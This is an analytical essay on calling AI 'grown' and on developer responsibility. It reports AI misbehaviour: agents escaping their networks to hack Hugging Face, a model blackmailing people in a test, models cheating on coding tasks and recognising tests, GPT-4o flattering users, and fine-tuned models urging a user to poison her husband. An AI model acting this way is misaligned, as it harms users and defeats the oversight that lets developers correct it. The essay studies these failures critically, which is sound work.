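Bender thinks the name of the field has had a similar effect since the beginning. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal for a summer project in 1956. He and his three co-authors wanted a label that would unite the varied problems they hoped to study, appeal to their funder and set them apart from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. Companies now apply the label to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, match faces and hold conversations. According to Bender, the shared label suggests a single technology that can learn almost anything, when people built these systems separately for different purposes. Calling AI "grown"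 could strengthen the illusion, since it brings to mind one organism with many talents. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna also wrote *The AI Con* (2025), a book about how to fight what its subtitle calls "Big Tech's Hype".

Her point about separate systems is correct for proteins and chess, but it works less well for language models, because a single model can translate, summarise and write programs. Her doubts about benchmarks also have less force when a model does something striking outside a benchmark. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI said its agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models, after using previously unknown software flaws to get out of their own networks. People can argue about whether the agents reasoned, but the evidence of what they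 did doesn't depend on a test score.

Fluent conversation can evidently give AI a mystique without any talk of growth, so dropping the word "grown" would remove only one source of it. Bender's history includes the example of ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It ran on a simple set of rules. If a user typed "You hate me", it swapped the pronouns, added a stock phrase and asked what made the user think so. Weizenbaum had written the rules himself and knew exactly how the program worked, but some users still credited it with understanding.

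### The carmaker comparison

Jack Clark, who uses the growth metaphor himself, has also described how strange such talk would sound in another industry. In April 2025, writing about a Google DeepMind paper, he asked readers to imagine that Ford had listed "Car as an adversary" among the long-term issues with its vehicles (quoted in Willison, 2025). When asked what this means, Ford replies that it can't rule out that a car might decide to start running over crowds of people, and calls this a long-term research challenge.

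Nobody would admire Ford for saying this about its cars, and a regulator would probably want them off the road within days. Yet AI companies, including Clark's own, say comparable things about their products and go on selling them. Salvaggio argues that awe explains the difference, and that without it people would regard a technology its makers can't control as "a shoddy system".

He may have a point, because admitting ignorance about AI seems to inspire awe mainly when the unexplained behaviour is clever or sinister. In April 2025 OpenAI said that "more research is needed" to understand why its o3 and o4-mini models were making things up more often than earlier ones, as TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO* reported. Like Amodei when he wrote about plants and bacteria, OpenAI couldn't explain what training had produced, but a chatbot that gets more facts wrong sounds like a worse product rather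 than a new intelligence.

This suggests a rough test for whether a developer is using the metaphor to make AI seem more impressive. A developer that doesn't understand its models should admit this as readily about their failures as about their abilities. If it talks of growth only when a model has done something impressive, it is using the metaphor to sell.

People may keep buying AI products simply because they are useful and the frightening outcomes seem remote. Patients take drugs that nobody can fully explain, and most aren't in awe of them. So the fact that people buy AI despite the warnings doesn't show that the warnings help to sell it.

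### Motive and sincerity

AI companies have less reason to make their products seem mysterious because some of their customers want the opposite. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) says Amodei told *Fortune* that businesses want models that are easily controlled and understood. This is plausible, because a bank that wants help with loan applications needs to know what the model will do with them. Telling its compliance department that nobody can predict what will grow would not meet that need.

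The motive also doesn't fit some of the people who use the phrase most. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are selling a book but not an AI model, say AI is "grown, not crafted" to argue that companies should stop building more powerful AI.

Still, the same mystery could put off a bank and attract an investor or a young researcher. The State of AI, a little-known website, argues that talking about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) was for years an easy way for Anthropic to distinguish itself from rivals. It gives the example of the researcher Jacob Coxon, who joined because of the company's reputation for safety and has since left. If this is right, talking about danger helped Anthropic recruit staff, although a reputation for taking danger seriously is not quite the same as mystique. Some critics also suspect that companies play up the danger to win regulation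 that suits them.

The growth metaphor can make AI seem more powerful and mysterious even when the people using it are sincere, because an audience can hear an honest statement and come away believing more than the evidence supports. For example, a mountaineer who truthfully says that nobody knows whether anyone can reach the summit makes the expedition more glamorous.

Companies also choose which sincere statements to repeat. Anthropic's thousands of employees must say many things they believe about its models, and the stirring ones are presumably more likely to end up in a keynote speech. Financial interests can also shape what people sincerely believe. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, Amodei and his six co-founders together own about 10 per cent of Anthropic, a stake worth roughly $150 billion when the company went public in November 2026. They could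 be entirely right about what they have made, but they have a large financial incentive not to doubt it.

Comparing the wording with the evidence is therefore more useful than guessing at motives. Amodei's comparison with a bacterial colony holds up fairly well, because he hedged it and said what developers do control. He is less careful in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he writes that "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" without mentioning who will hand it over, though his own company is one of the candidates.

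### What Anthropic told investors

Companies describe the same models to different audiences, including investors. Before a company first sells shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO), American law requires it to publish a prospectus that sets out the risks. Investors can sue if the prospectus omits or misstates something important. The State of AI points out that a warning in a prospectus therefore has a different standing from one in a speech. Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026, so it can be compared with what the company says elsewhere.

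Anthropic's promotional language around its IPO was as grand as critics would expect. In a video for investors, Amodei said that "we can create an age of miracles" if the company does this right, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) reports that on the day trading began he called the advent of machine intelligence "one of the seminal moments in human history". The founders' letter in the prospectus opens its case with "To build AI is to harness cognition itself", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The founders include Olah and Clark, two of the people most closely associated with saying that AI is grown, but here they wrote "build", and the sentence expresses no less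 awe.

Anthropic's technical reports are drier. Its account of the blackmail test gave the scenario, the two options and the percentage, and those details allowed Salvaggio to criticize the story closely.

The risk factors take up nearly a third of the 335-page prospectus, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts them at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing for Meta's IPO. Some of that length is ordinary legal caution, since a company is safer listing a risk that never happens than omitting one that does.

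Anthropic repeated its admission of ignorance in its IPO filing. According to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*, the company conceded that it may not fully understand its models or always know why they act as they do. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, had seen a draft a month earlier. In it, Anthropic said that models sometimes develop unexpected capabilities in training, which it may discover only after release and after serious safety incidents. It also said that models may recognise when they are being tested, which it called a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety. CBS News adds that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

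This is good evidence that the admission is sincere, because Anthropic repeated it in a document that could frighten buyers and that lawyers had presumably read line by line. It also closely matches Salvaggio's description of a lack of control without the awe. In a risk factor, an unexpected capability that would have sounded like a marvel in a keynote speech reads as a defect that the company may not find in time.

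But parts of the prospectus do add to AI's mystique. Hindustan Times reports that in the draft Anthropic argued AI could reshape the world economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity or the internet did. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes a boast about "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that Anthropic treats the possibility that its models are or could become sentient as a business risk, though the company doesn't claim that Claude is conscious. Warnings can also make the product seem more impressive, because people don't expect a weak program to threaten humanity.

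Readers disagree about whether Anthropic played the danger up or down in its IPO filing. Mills calls the risk factors the wildest in the history of IPOs. Thezvi, after a close reading, thinks Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Mills is comparing Anthropic with other companies that have sold shares, while thezvi is comparing the filing with what people at Anthropic believe. Wang and Soni report, for instance, that the Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. A statement that AI could pose "existential risks" is rather mild by comparison. If thezvi is right, Anthropic apparently judged that too much talk of danger would put investors off, which would weaken the claim that it uses danger as a selling point.

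OpenAI would make a useful comparison, but it has filed its prospectus only confidentially, and its full list of risks was still private in November 2026, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business* describes an earlier document that OpenAI gave to private investors. Mint highlights dependence on Microsoft, a chip shortage and many lawsuits, which are risks a company could face even if its products weren't "grown".

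Anthropic's warnings didn't put investors off. The company had planned to sell shares at $70 to $78 but sold them at $83, and the price closed 17 per cent higher after the first day of trading, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). WGCU also reports that revenue for the first half of the year rose 1,300 per cent to $16.3 billion. That is enough to excite investors who have never considered whether AI is grown or built, so the demand for shares doesn't show that the warnings attracted them.

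Changes in the expected price also suggest that buyers paid more attention to Anthropic's accounts and the stock market than to talk of miracles or extinction. In early October, days after Reuters had reported the warnings about existential risk, prospective buyers still thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. The Paypers reports that they lowered their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances later that month, and lowered them again after technology shares fell in November. The full risk factors also came out in late October, so they may have contributed to the first drop.

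## The reply that developers are reporting how little they understand

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it doesn't fully understand its own models, much as Amodei had told the public eighteen months earlier. People who defend the growth metaphor think it is a short, accurate way of saying so. In their view, a developer that said it "built" a model would be claiming a mastery that nobody has.

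The defence begins with Amodei's contrast between language models and ordinary software, which does what somebody programmed it to do. Soares drew the same contrast when an interviewer from Persuasion magazine asked him what "grown" meant. He and Yudkowsky add, on the website for their book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, that AIs violate many assumptions people usually make about human inventions.

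One of those assumptions is that developers can find a fault and fix it without disturbing much else. If a food delivery app charges a customer's tip twice, a programmer can look for the faulty line, correct it and expect most of the app to work as before. A language model that gets sums wrong has no faulty line to correct. Its developers can train it on more sums, but then they have to check what else has changed.

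This is a good reason to deny that anyone programmed the model's behaviour, but a weaker reason to deny that anyone built the model. Medieval masons built cathedrals by rule of thumb, without a theory of the loads, and some of the vaults collapsed. At the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that models are not like code, "where you can do formal verification" (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification). But hardly any commercial software has such a proof, and people still say that programmers built it. "Built" misleads mainly when listeners think it means that somebody planned the finished product.

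### What researchers can explain

How little developers understand depends on what interpretability research has achieved. Anthropic's researchers first looked at single neurons, the small units of calculation inside a language model, and found that most responded to several unrelated words and ideas. They concluded that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

Suppose a model has two neurons and must represent three topics. It could activate the first neuron for rivers, the second for taxes, and both for cheese. Someone who watched only the first neuron couldn't tell rivers from cheese, but watching both would be enough to tell all three topics apart, as long as the text was never about rivers and taxes at once.

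Researchers use a technique called a sparse autoencoder to find such combinations automatically. They train a second, simpler network to re-express the activity inside the model as a sum of a few items from a very long list of candidate concepts, or "features". People, or another AI system, then name each feature by looking at the passages where it is most active. One of Amodei's examples is a feature for literal or figurative hedging or hesitating. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the name suggests, as they did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

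Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If he is right, Anthropic found roughly 3 per cent of Sonnet's concepts at most.

By April 2025 the company had also traced some "circuits", chains of features that activate one another. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and the features for Texas and "capital" together activate one for Austin. The answer alone would not reveal these steps, because a model that had memorised the question might also output "Austin".

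However, Amodei says researchers had found only a small number of circuits by hand, and he expects a model to contain millions. He doesn't say how often an attempt to trace one fails. The Dallas example therefore shows that researchers can explain some answers, but not that they could explain any answer a customer might complain about.

Amodei describes another experiment that comes closer to what a customer would need. A "red team" deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" had to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but the blue teams knew there was something to find, whereas the developer of a new model doesn't know which flaws it has, or how many.

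Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027. In autumn 2026, the company was still warning investors that it might discover some of its models' abilities only after release. So the defenders are right that there is a great deal developers don't understand, although the amount is shrinking.

### Why ignorance calls for more care

Developers' ignorance of how their models will behave can be a reason to expect more of them, though critics fear they will use it as an excuse. A developer that releases a model knowing it can't reliably predict what the model will do is knowingly exposing other people to a risk that nobody can predict. It therefore owes the public more care than the maker of an ordinary, well-understood program does.

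Similarly, a driver isn't at fault for fog, but she should slow down because she can't see what is ahead. This fits Kroll's point that people can hold a company to a standard of care even when it can't foresee specific effects.

Amodei's public statements are evidence that developers know they can't predict their models. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody truly knows what models are capable of "until they're deployed to a million people". Researchers and government institutes can test a model first, but he said there was "no way to be sure", just as no quality inspector could guarantee that a particular person will never behave badly.

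But "can't predict" could mean several things. The makers of the imaginary skin-cancer system knew its error rate but not which patients the errors would affect, and insurers run sound businesses on that kind of knowledge. Not knowing the error rate is much worse, and so is not having thought of the kind of failure that eventually happens. Amodei's admission includes these worse cases, since he expects people to put new models to harmful uses that the company hadn't anticipated.

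One objection is that people have released many useful things before they understood them, including some medicines. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that cars and planes became much safer because people used them, noticed problems and made adjustments. They say OpenAI made its language models far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in the same way, by releasing them and patching what went wrong rather than by discovering a single solution.

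This is a good objection to a rule that nobody may release anything until they understand it. But the argument from ignorance is for more care, which needn't mean waiting for a complete explanation. A developer can release a model to a few people first, tell them what the developer doesn't know about it, watch what happens and keep the ability to withdraw it. Early aeroplanes were dangerous, but the pilots knew that and took much of the risk themselves. If Amodei is right about the million people, the first million users of a new model are taking part in a test, and many of them probably think they are using a finished product.

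Anthropic takes some of these precautions. Amodei says the company monitors how people use each model, so that signs of a danger in "model six" might show up in model five. He also says it delayed the first version of Claude by about six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was, giving up a chance to beat ChatGPT to market. Although this is his account of his own company, it shows that a developer can treat ignorance as a reason to wait.

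Yudkowsky and Soares think that releasing AIs and repairing them afterwards will eventually stop working, because engineers will have no second try once an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone and resist correction. Barnett and colleagues reply that AIs will first pass through many intermediate stages, when they can resist control only in some circumstances. They compare AIs at these stages to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world either. They argue that this would give people time to notice problems and correct them. But a developer that can't predict its next model's abilities will have trouble knowing which stage it has reached, so it still needs to take extra care even if progress is gradual.

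The principle about unpredictable risks should also be limited to cases where the harm could be serious and nobody can say how serious. A chainsaw is well understood, but its maker should take more care than the inventor of a new board game, even if nobody can predict how the game will affect the families who play it. The principle covers a chatbot that gives medical advice or an agent with access to a company's computers, but hardly a program that only writes limericks. Amodei seems to accept something similar when he says that companies don't use models in some financial and safety-critical settings, because developers can't fully limit the errors and a few of them could be very harmful.

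With that qualification, not understanding a system is a poor excuse for carelessness. That doesn't mean a developer deserves blame for every surprise, since even a careful developer may fail to prevent some.

### What Anthropic says about its own responsibility

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out at length the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its models to have. Anthropic published it in January 2026 and uses it in training, and the main intended reader is Claude itself. It describes Anthropic as the entity that "trains and is ultimately responsible for Claude".

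Anthropic clearly accepts responsibility there, though the passage is about whose instructions Claude should trust most. Under the same passage, companies that build products on Claude must accept Anthropic's usage policies, and by doing so they also take on responsibility for appropriate use within their platforms.

A later sentence sounds stronger: "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless." Askell and colleagues write this just after saying that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. They admit that competition, limited time and immature science affect how well Anthropic can treat Claude and the rest of the world. But a driver who crashes while speeding in fog is still responsible even if everyone else was speeding, and the company is likewise declining to use its rivals as an excuse.

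But "our actions" means what Anthropic does, and the company doesn't say there that it will answer for everything Claude does. The passage is also part of a discussion of Claude's welfare. It ends with an apology to Claude, in case Claude's interests matter morally and Anthropic is harming them unnecessarily.

The constitution contains plenty of growth imagery too. Askell and colleagues want to cultivate good judgement in Claude, and they compare the document to a trellis that leaves room for "organic growth". Unlike some slogans about growing AI, these passages also describe the developer's role. Anthropic inevitably shapes Claude's personality, they write, and once the company has decided to create Claude, "even inaction is a kind of action". On this view, a trait isn't a natural event merely because nobody at the company intended it, and if Anthropic notices the trait and leaves it alone,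 that is also a choice.

Askell and colleagues also compare creating Claude with raising a child, but they add that Anthropic has much more influence than a parent does, and that it has a commercial incentive that might affect which traits it brings out. Both differences make the company more responsible for Claude's traits than a parent is for a child's.

The comparison with a child could still shift responsibility in the long run. Parents answer for a toddler's behaviour but not usually for a forty-year-old's. Askell and colleagues hope to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases, and they want it to "take ownership of its behavior and mistakes" as a mature adult would. This is sensible advice on how a model should respond to its errors, but if read as an account of who should answer for them, it would make Claude the kind of scapegoat that Nissenbaum warned about. The phrase "ultimately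 responsible" counts against that reading. Unlike a child, a model doesn't come of age, and it has no money to compensate anyone.

### Whether candour is enough

A critic could say that Anthropic loses nothing by saying this. In the sentences about responsibility, it doesn't promise to compensate anyone who is harmed or name an outside body that could penalise it. Anthropic does promise to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended, for example in the reports it publishes about its models. That openness is part of accountability, but accountability also requires someone with the power to judge the company's explanation and act on it.

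*Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* reports a version of this complaint from some readers, who think the constitution doesn't go far enough and ask how Anthropic can justify its actions overall given everything it admits there. The legal scholar Yuval Shany objects to the choice of audience in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. He says that if Anthropic thought the text was inaccessible to the public, it should have produced a version that suited them better. In *Claude’s new constitution*, which announced the document, Anthropic hopes that future models, which have no power to fine it, will look back on the document as an honest and sincere attempt to explain its motives.

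Amodei's essay is open to the same criticism. He calls it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful AI systems work, and he asks governments to restrict chip exports to China, partly to give interpretability more time. But he proposes only "light-touch" rules for developers, such as a duty to disclose safety practices, because he argues that interpretability is too immature for a law to specify what companies should test. This may well be true, but it is also convenient for his company, which would have to do the tests.

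However, this candour can put off customers such as banks. Amodei notes that the law can even prevent lenders from using opaque AI models to assess mortgages, because lenders must be able to explain their decisions.

An admission can also be used against a developer later. Suppose a company says publicly that it can't predict its models' behavior, and one of them then causes an accident. The company can't credibly claim that it thought the model was fully predictable, and investigators can ask what it did about a risk it had already described. Even an admission that was easy to make can therefore help people hold the company to account, but it carries no penalty unless someone uses it.

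### Whether the metaphor exaggerates the ignorance

Barnett and colleagues, co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, doubt that developers are as ignorant as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Barnett and colleagues have an interest in the answer, because critics say their company's work will destroy the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which produced results that would have been hard to predict, such as the human taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think this comparison exaggerates the unpredictability, and conclude that "you do get what you train for." Evolution can influence an animal only through its genome, which contains nothing that the animal learns during its life. Training adjusts all of a model's weights directly, which gives much finer control over the result. They think training is more like a human upbringing. If everyone around a child regards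 lending money at interest as immoral, the child will very probably grow up to think so too.

They are right that the adjustments in training reach much further into a model than evolution reaches into a brain. But engineers can adjust every weight without knowing the combined effect. The upbringing example also doesn't settle what happens in unfamiliar cases, which include many of the questions people ask a model. We can predict that the child will grow up to disapprove of moneylenders, but it is harder to predict what she will think of a car lease.

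*Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* gives another reason not to rely too much on the comparison with upbringing. It considers human learning a better comparison than statistics for how these systems learn, but warns that the resemblance is limited. Children do better when lessons progress from easy to hard, which suggests that models should too, yet the essay's author had seen no convincing demonstration of this. The essay recommends specifying which aspect of AI a comparison applies to. "The mechanisms inside a model are grown" would be a better claim than "AI is grown", because it doesn't imply that nobody understands the training objective, the system prompt or the decision to release.

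The record of released models also gives some support to the view that developers know what they are doing. In *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Collier discusses Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot persona that flew into a jealous rage after failing to break up a journalist's marriage. She says developers now have techniques that deal with this sort of behaviour reasonably well. When she wrote, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and open hostility like Sydney's was extremely rare.

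Rare failures can still affect many people at that scale. If one user in a million had such an experience each week, that would be 700 people. A model that behaves well in conversation may still behave badly elsewhere, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Developers have learned to make many failures less common, but they can't say which ones remain.

The objection doesn't help developers escape responsibility. If they understand and control their models better than the metaphor suggests, they have less excuse when a model does harm. If they don't, they need to take extra care. A company that claims fine control over a model when selling it can't reasonably claim to be helpless when someone complains about it.

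### Grown from human text

Yudkowsky and Soares use the growth metaphor partly to argue that AIs will have alien motives, because nobody can put values into them by hand. Collier replies that developers grow these systems from human writing, which is full of human values and ways of thinking, so the result may be more like us than a hand-built machine would be.

The misbehaviour so far fits Collier's view fairly well. Sydney behaved like a jealous ex-girlfriend. When chatbots flatter people into depending on them, Collier finds the motive entirely comprehensible, since flattery keeps users engaged and so makes money. Barnett and colleagues say the same about the evidence Yudkowsky and Soares offer for alien drives, which includes a model that blackmailed people in a test, another that cheated on coding tasks, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". All of this is bad, but it is familiar from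 human history.

Collier also notes that Yudkowsky already expected AIs to end up with alien values in 2006, when he assumed that people would write AI by hand. This suggests that his conclusion never depended on AI being grown. He could consistently answer that a superintelligence would be dangerous however people made it, and more dangerous because they can't read its workings. But then the metaphor only supplements his argument for alarm, which has to rest mostly on other grounds.

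If Collier is right, the growth metaphor needn't make AI more mysterious. An AI grown from a library sounds less alien than one grown like a bacterial colony, even if both descriptions refer to the same training. But a less alien AI may not be any safer. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues objects that humans don't share one another's preferences either, and that a single superintelligent human could also be a disaster.

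However, human failings are easier to anticipate than alien ones. A developer that trains a model on a huge amount of human writing can expect that writing to contain some lying, flattery and bigotry. The developer may not know when these will appear in the model's answers, but it has good reason to test for them before release.

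## How far a model's faults trace back to its developers' decisions

Critics of the growth metaphor tend to assume that developers control their models well enough to be held responsible for what goes wrong, while defenders stress how little control developers have. Both can be right, because controlling a fault takes several abilities, and a developer can have only some of them.

Suppose a new footbridge sways alarmingly the first time a crowd crosses it. The engineers may not have been able to foresee this from their drawings, but they could have detected it before the opening by asking two hundred volunteers to walk across. Whether or not they can explain the swaying afterwards, they can correct it, if only by limiting how many people use the bridge at once. If they never ran the test with volunteers, being unable to foresee the problem from the drawings hardly excuses them.

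A developer may be able to foresee a fault in a model, detect it before release, explain it afterwards or correct it. Calling the model "grown" mostly implies that the developer couldn't foresee or explain the fault. But blame often depends on whether the developer could have detected the fault in time, and on how quickly it acted once it knew.

### The flattering update

In April 2025 an OpenAI update caused GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, to flatter users. A week later, OpenAI admitted in a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the new version had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

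When OpenAI trains a model with rewards, it combines several into one score. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, so this reward can favour agreement. OpenAI also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

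An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while a reward based on users' clicks gives the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the developers make the main reward 80 per cent of the score, honesty wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they make it 60 per cent, flattery wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training will push the model towards flattery even though nobody told it to flatter anyone.

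OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery for a while, and its published rules for its models discourage it. Yet none of the tests it used to decide whether a model could launch covered flattery. The update did well on the tests OpenAI did run, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the test results and user feedback over these impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

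The trial with users was a poor check for flattery because it measured whether people liked the model, and people will probably like a model that flatters them. The testers' doubts were the only evidence that did not have the same bias as the new reward.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. It changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It could do this because it runs the model on its own computers. It didn't need to fully explain the flattery first, and its account of the cause is still tentative, with phrases such as "early assessment" and "likely".

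OpenAI was right to say in its post-mortem, "We can't predict every issue," and any defender of the growth metaphor would agree. But OpenAI didn't need to predict this one, because it already knew that models could flatter people. It could have tested for flattery before the launch, as it has since promised to do.

### Grok's instructions

Human decisions are even easier to find in the case of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and invoked Hitler. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that days earlier xAI had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

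xAI apologised and said that the root cause was an update to a "code path upstream" of the chatbot. According to The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*, it added that this was "independent of the underlying language model". The update had unexpectedly brought in a set of outdated instructions about how to interpret users' posts, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* explains. The instructions were live for 16 hours. xAI then removed the old code and said it would publish the new system prompt.

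xAI blamed software that people had written, but its owner, Elon Musk, gave different explanations. On 9 July he said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later he put at least some of the fault in the model's weights, writing that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces that post.

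Both explanations could be partly right. An instruction to be politically incorrect can bring out only what a model is able to say, and xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X. Czopek thinks the instructions and the training material probably both contributed. Even if Musk is right, Grok's posts still trace back to its developer's decisions, because "garbage coming in" describes training data, which a developer chooses. Musk also expected the company's next foundation model to be much better.

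xAI couldn't have predicted the exact posts. Still, anyone who gives that instruction to a chatbot trained on social media should expect some offensive replies, and could look for them by trying it out on a few hundred provocative messages first.

The apology also leaves people out, though it doesn't use the growth metaphor. xAI attributed the trouble to "an update" without mentioning who wrote or approved it.

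### The goblins

OpenAI's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. This did little harm, but the company traced the source unusually thoroughly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the search.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff were checking it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked them to check for those too. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

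Mentions of goblins increased again with GPT-5.4, and a second inquiry found that they clustered among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That setting produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Staff then compared answers from training that did and didn't mention goblins or gremlins, given to the same tasks. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked, the reward for being nerdy gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned them.

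This didn't explain why goblins also turned up when the Nerdy setting was off. OpenAI tracked answers with and without the setting during training and found that mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in both. It thinks the habit carried over from the Nerdy answers to the others, and that later training made it worse by reusing some of the model's own answers as examples. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

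OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, so it had to add a written instruction in Codex, its programming tool, to stop that model from mentioning goblins.

OpenAI's language here is oddly mixed. It writes that the habit "crept in subtly" and that the goblins "kept multiplying", which is very close to the picture Dijkstra disliked in the word "bug". Yet OpenAI also says who did it and what they did: "We unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures." "Unknowingly" is fair, since hardly anyone rewarding playful language would have thought to worry about goblins.

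### Bad code and murderous advice

Defenders have stronger evidence in experiments whose results surprised the researchers. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, reported what Betley called "a totally accidental finding", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

To study models that write insecure code, researchers fine-tuned several large models, including GPT-4o, by training them a little further on 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request, such as "Write a function that copies a file", with code that hackers could exploit. None of the examples included a warning that the code was unsafe.

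As expected, the fine-tuned models wrote insecure code. But when a researcher told one of them that they were fed up with their husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. It also said that AIs should enslave humans. The fine-tuning examples contained nothing about husbands or slavery. Researchers call a model "misaligned" when it acts against the goals or values that people intended it to have. Betley's group called this spread from one narrow fault to many others "emergent misalignment".

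The often-quoted 20 per cent rate of bad answers comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The lower figure is the better guide, though it is still high for a model that almost never gave such answers before the fine-tuning.

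Nobody on the team had foreseen this, but they needed no special equipment to detect it. They asked the model to rate its own alignment, and its answer was 40 out of 100. They then asked it some ordinary questions. A company that had fine-tuned a model on sloppy code could have done the same, but it would have had to think of asking a programming assistant about unrelated topics such as marriage.

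An explanation came later, in an OpenAI study called *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). The researchers compared the features active inside GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. They found ten features that had become more active and that strongly affected the bad behaviour. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down in the misaligned versions suppressed the misalignment.

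One rough explanation is that a model trained on a vast amount of text learns to write in the voices of many characters, including villains. Fine-tuning the model on insecure code makes it more likely to write such code, and it can do this by strengthening a villain's voice, because a villain would hand over insecure code. The model then also picks up the villain's views on unrelated subjects, such as how to treat a husband or whether to seek world domination.

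In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with such features in other models, and found recurring stories about villainous characters and domination. This fits Collier's view that the faults of these models are human ones.

The explanation is incomplete, and some of the evidence is weaker than the first reports suggested. *Anthropomorphic misalignment* research, as its critics call it, often relies on a single figure, the percentage of answers judged misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that this figure depends on the judge model, the threshold and the questions. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, found similar rates after fine-tuning on harmless material, including 5.88 per cent after training on examples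 of aesthetic preferences. If that result holds up, a developer can't avoid the problem just by removing malicious examples.

### Whether emergent misalignment was avoidable

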